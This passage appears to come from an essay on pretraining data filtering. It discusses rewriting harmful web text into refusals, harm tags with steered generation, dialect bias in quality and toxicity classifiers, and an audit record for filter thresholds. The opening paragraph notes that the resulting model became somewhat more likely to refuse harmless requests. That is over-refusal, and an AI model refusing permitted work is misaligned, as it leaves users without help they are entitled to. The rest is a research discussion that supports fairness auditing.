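Maini and colleagues reused much of the harmful text they found by rewriting it or turning it into refusals and moral lessons. The rewritten pages alone came to more than 100 billion tokens, in formats from podcasts to classroom lectures. They also inserted a tag into harmful passages so that the model would learn to predict it when text was becoming harmful. During generation, a search procedure favours continuations that make the tag unlikely. The full set of methods reduced compliance with harmful requests from 38.8 to 8.4 per cent without lowering scores on standard tests, though the model became somewhat more likely to refuse harmless requests.

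Rewriting a page can preserve its subject but lose the facts. The page about the postcard of a lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation between a child and a parent. The published opening omits the year and the town, and describes the victims hanging from trees, a detail missing from the original caption. A model trained on it might learn that lynching was wrong but not what happened in Duluth.

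The greater risk for dialect is that every rewritten page takes on the style of the model that rewrote it. Someone's account of police violence, written in AAL, might become a lesson in standard English. The page would still count as kept, so a keep-rate ratio would show no loss. To avoid missing harm, the team used the higher of two safety ratings for each page, so a mistake by either classifier could send a harmless page for rewriting. The project's reported results don't cover dialect.

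A team that rewrites text should have dialect speakers compare a sample of pages before and after. A gentler method is to put the explanation before the original text and leave the author's words unchanged. The team also needs a size-matched control, because extra text can hurt performance, as the gender-swapped sentences did in the BabyLM experiments.

Tags preserve the wording, so a mistaken tag does less harm than a mistaken deletion. But if the classifier tags harmless dialect more often than harmless standard English, the model may learn to associate the dialect with danger, and the search procedure would then steer it away from writing in it. An auditor can test for this association by taking matched pairs of harmless sentences, one in each dialect, and comparing the probability the model assigns to the tag after each.

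### Filtering less

Quality filters often remove far more text than safety filters. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, rules alone keep 13 per cent of the pool and the full DCLM-Baseline recipe keeps 2.1 per cent, so deduplication and the quality classifier discard about five-sixths of what the rules keep. A team could lower the quality threshold without changing anything else.

The paper's case for unfiltered text gives only limited support for this because, for a full web crawl, it depends on far more computing power than developers have today. The researchers also mostly measured how well the models predicted C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of synthetic textbooks, all of which are filtered or machine-written. They didn't test dialect or whether the models became more abusive, and their models had no post-training.

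They did look for one kind of bad data, which was false facts. They searched for pages relevant to exam questions on four subjects, including astronomy and world religions, and found at least ten times as many pages that supported the right answer as contradicted it. This is some reassurance that unfiltered web text won't teach a model many false facts about these subjects, but it doesn't show how much of that text contains insults or private data.

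Loosening a threshold is also an inefficient way to help a dialect. In the earlier example, dialect documents score 0.3 standard deviations lower on average. A filter that keeps 10 per cent of standard text keeps dialect text at 0.57 times that rate. The ratio rises only to 0.63 if the filter keeps 20 per cent of standard text, and to 0.73 if it keeps 40 per cent. The team would have to accept four times as much standard text, much of it poor, and dialect would still be at a disadvantage. A random sample of dialect documents, or a better quality classifier, would help the dialect while letting in less poor text.

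Filtering less makes most sense when the team is short of unique text or when many groups and topics lose text at once. Separate quality and safety scores make this safer, because the team can lower the quality threshold without changing the safety threshold. With a merged score, lowering the threshold would also let in more harmful pages.

### When the separate scores are biased too

Separating the scores doesn't remove their errors, because they still come from the same biased classifiers. A toxicity classifier that mistakes friendly slang for abuse will do so whether its score is used as a gate or added to a sum, and filters that flag too many mentions of women or transgender people won't improve because quality is scored separately. But separation lets the team measure these errors and adjust for them, as these invented figures for a toxicity gate illustrate.

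| Drop documents with toxicity above | Harmful posts dropped | Harmless standard English dropped | Harmless dialect dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 2% | 12% |
| 0.7 | 72% | 1% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 45% | 0.2% | 1% |

Suppose the data contains 1,000 harmful posts and 10,000 harmless posts in the dialect. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 would keep 700 more of the harmless dialect posts and 80 more of the harmful ones. Many teams would accept that exchange for insults, but perhaps not for instructions for making weapons. At 0.7, the filter is still five times as likely to drop a harmless post in dialect as one in standard English. A team that finds this unacceptable can replace the toxicity classifier and keep the quality score.

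With a merged score, the team has only one threshold to move, and moving it also changes how much badly written text gets in. The team could instead change the weight on safety, but that changes the ranking of every document, including those unrelated to the dialect.

The objection is stronger when both scores penalise dialect, because a casual post may then fail both thresholds, and moving one won't keep it in the training data. The team then needs better classifiers, trained on examples that dialect speakers have labelled. Separate scores at least let the team see that both have the problem, but only if someone checks whose text fails. Without that check, a pipeline with several documented thresholds can be as unfair as one with a single score.

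### When a merged score is good enough

A team can keep a merged score if that score selects almost the same documents as separate gates would, and the few that differ don't come mostly from one dialect or topic. The score must also pass the test for harmful text.

The two selections are most likely to agree in collections with a narrow subject. The Apertus developers didn't run their toxicity filter on code and mathematics because they considered the restricted subject matter a sufficient filter. This assumption is reasonable for mathematical proofs but weaker for discussions attached to software projects, where people argue and insult each other.

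A team can also use a merged score as a quick first filter. With a loose threshold, it would remove mostly spam and pornography, which separate scores would reject anyway. The team could then run slower, separate classifiers on what remains. People should still read a sample of the rejected text, because the later classifiers won't run on it.

Any such approval applies only to the threshold and data that the team tested. A score that does little damage when it keeps 60 per cent of the text may do a lot when it keeps 10 per cent, and adding a new forum or language can change the result too.

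### An audit record

Maini and colleagues propose that every dataset come with a "Data Safety Report Card" giving its safety scores and the frequency of each kind of harm. An audit of a merged score also has to describe the text that was removed, which such a card leaves out, so the record below covers both the kept and the removed text.

The record gives results at the release threshold, a looser one and a stricter one, because other developers may filter the data again with the same scores. The team should set its targets and margins before it sees any results. The record uses a minimum of 0.8 for keep-rate ratios. This number comes from US employment practice, where regulators treat a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as a warning sign. It is a convention, and a team may have reasons to choose a stricter minimum.

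The team must test a trained model if the ratio is below 0.8, but a low ratio doesn't by itself stop a release. If the interval around the ratio includes 0.8, the team needs more documents. For a filter that keeps 9 per cent of standard text and has a measured ratio of 0.9, about 6,000 documents per group would be enough to show that the true ratio is above 0.8.

Sometimes the team can fix a failed entry by withdrawing a claim. If a score doesn't reduce hateful text, the team could release the data as filtered for quality only and warn users to apply their own safety filter. The team can't do this for private data or for material that is illegal to distribute.

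| Entry | What to report | Groups and thresholds | Stop the release if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Every step that drops or repeats text, what defines each score, and the formula that combines them | All thresholds used for the release | The team can't write down the rule, or relies on a score for safety without testing it |
| Harmful text | Enrichment ratio with its 95% interval, and the harmful share that remains | Each kind of harm the team claims to remove, for all pages and for well-written pages, at three thresholds | The interval at the release threshold extends above the target |
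| Dialects and authors | Keep-rate ratio for harmless text with its 95% interval, and the accuracy of the group labels before and after filtering | Two or three groups named in advance, at three thresholds | The whole interval is below 0.8 and nobody has tested a trained model on that group's language |
| Topics and registers | The same ratio for harmless text | Identity mentions, sexual health, forum posts, opinion and personal writing, at three thresholds | The whole interval is below 0.8, and the team has neither tested a model nor given a reason for removing the text |
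| Trained model | Bits per byte and accuracy on one task, from at least three training runs | Every group or topic with a ratio below 0.8, next to its comparison group, at the release threshold | The model does worse than one trained after random removal, by more than the agreed margin |
| Effect of merging | Difference between the models trained with the merged score and with separate gates | The group or topic with the largest loss, at the release threshold | The gates remove at least as much harm, and the merged score's model is worse by more than the agreed margin |
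| Dropped text | A random sample of rejected documents with their scores, open to outside auditors under suitable restrictions | All groups, at the release threshold | The team has kept no sample, so nobody can check the other entries |
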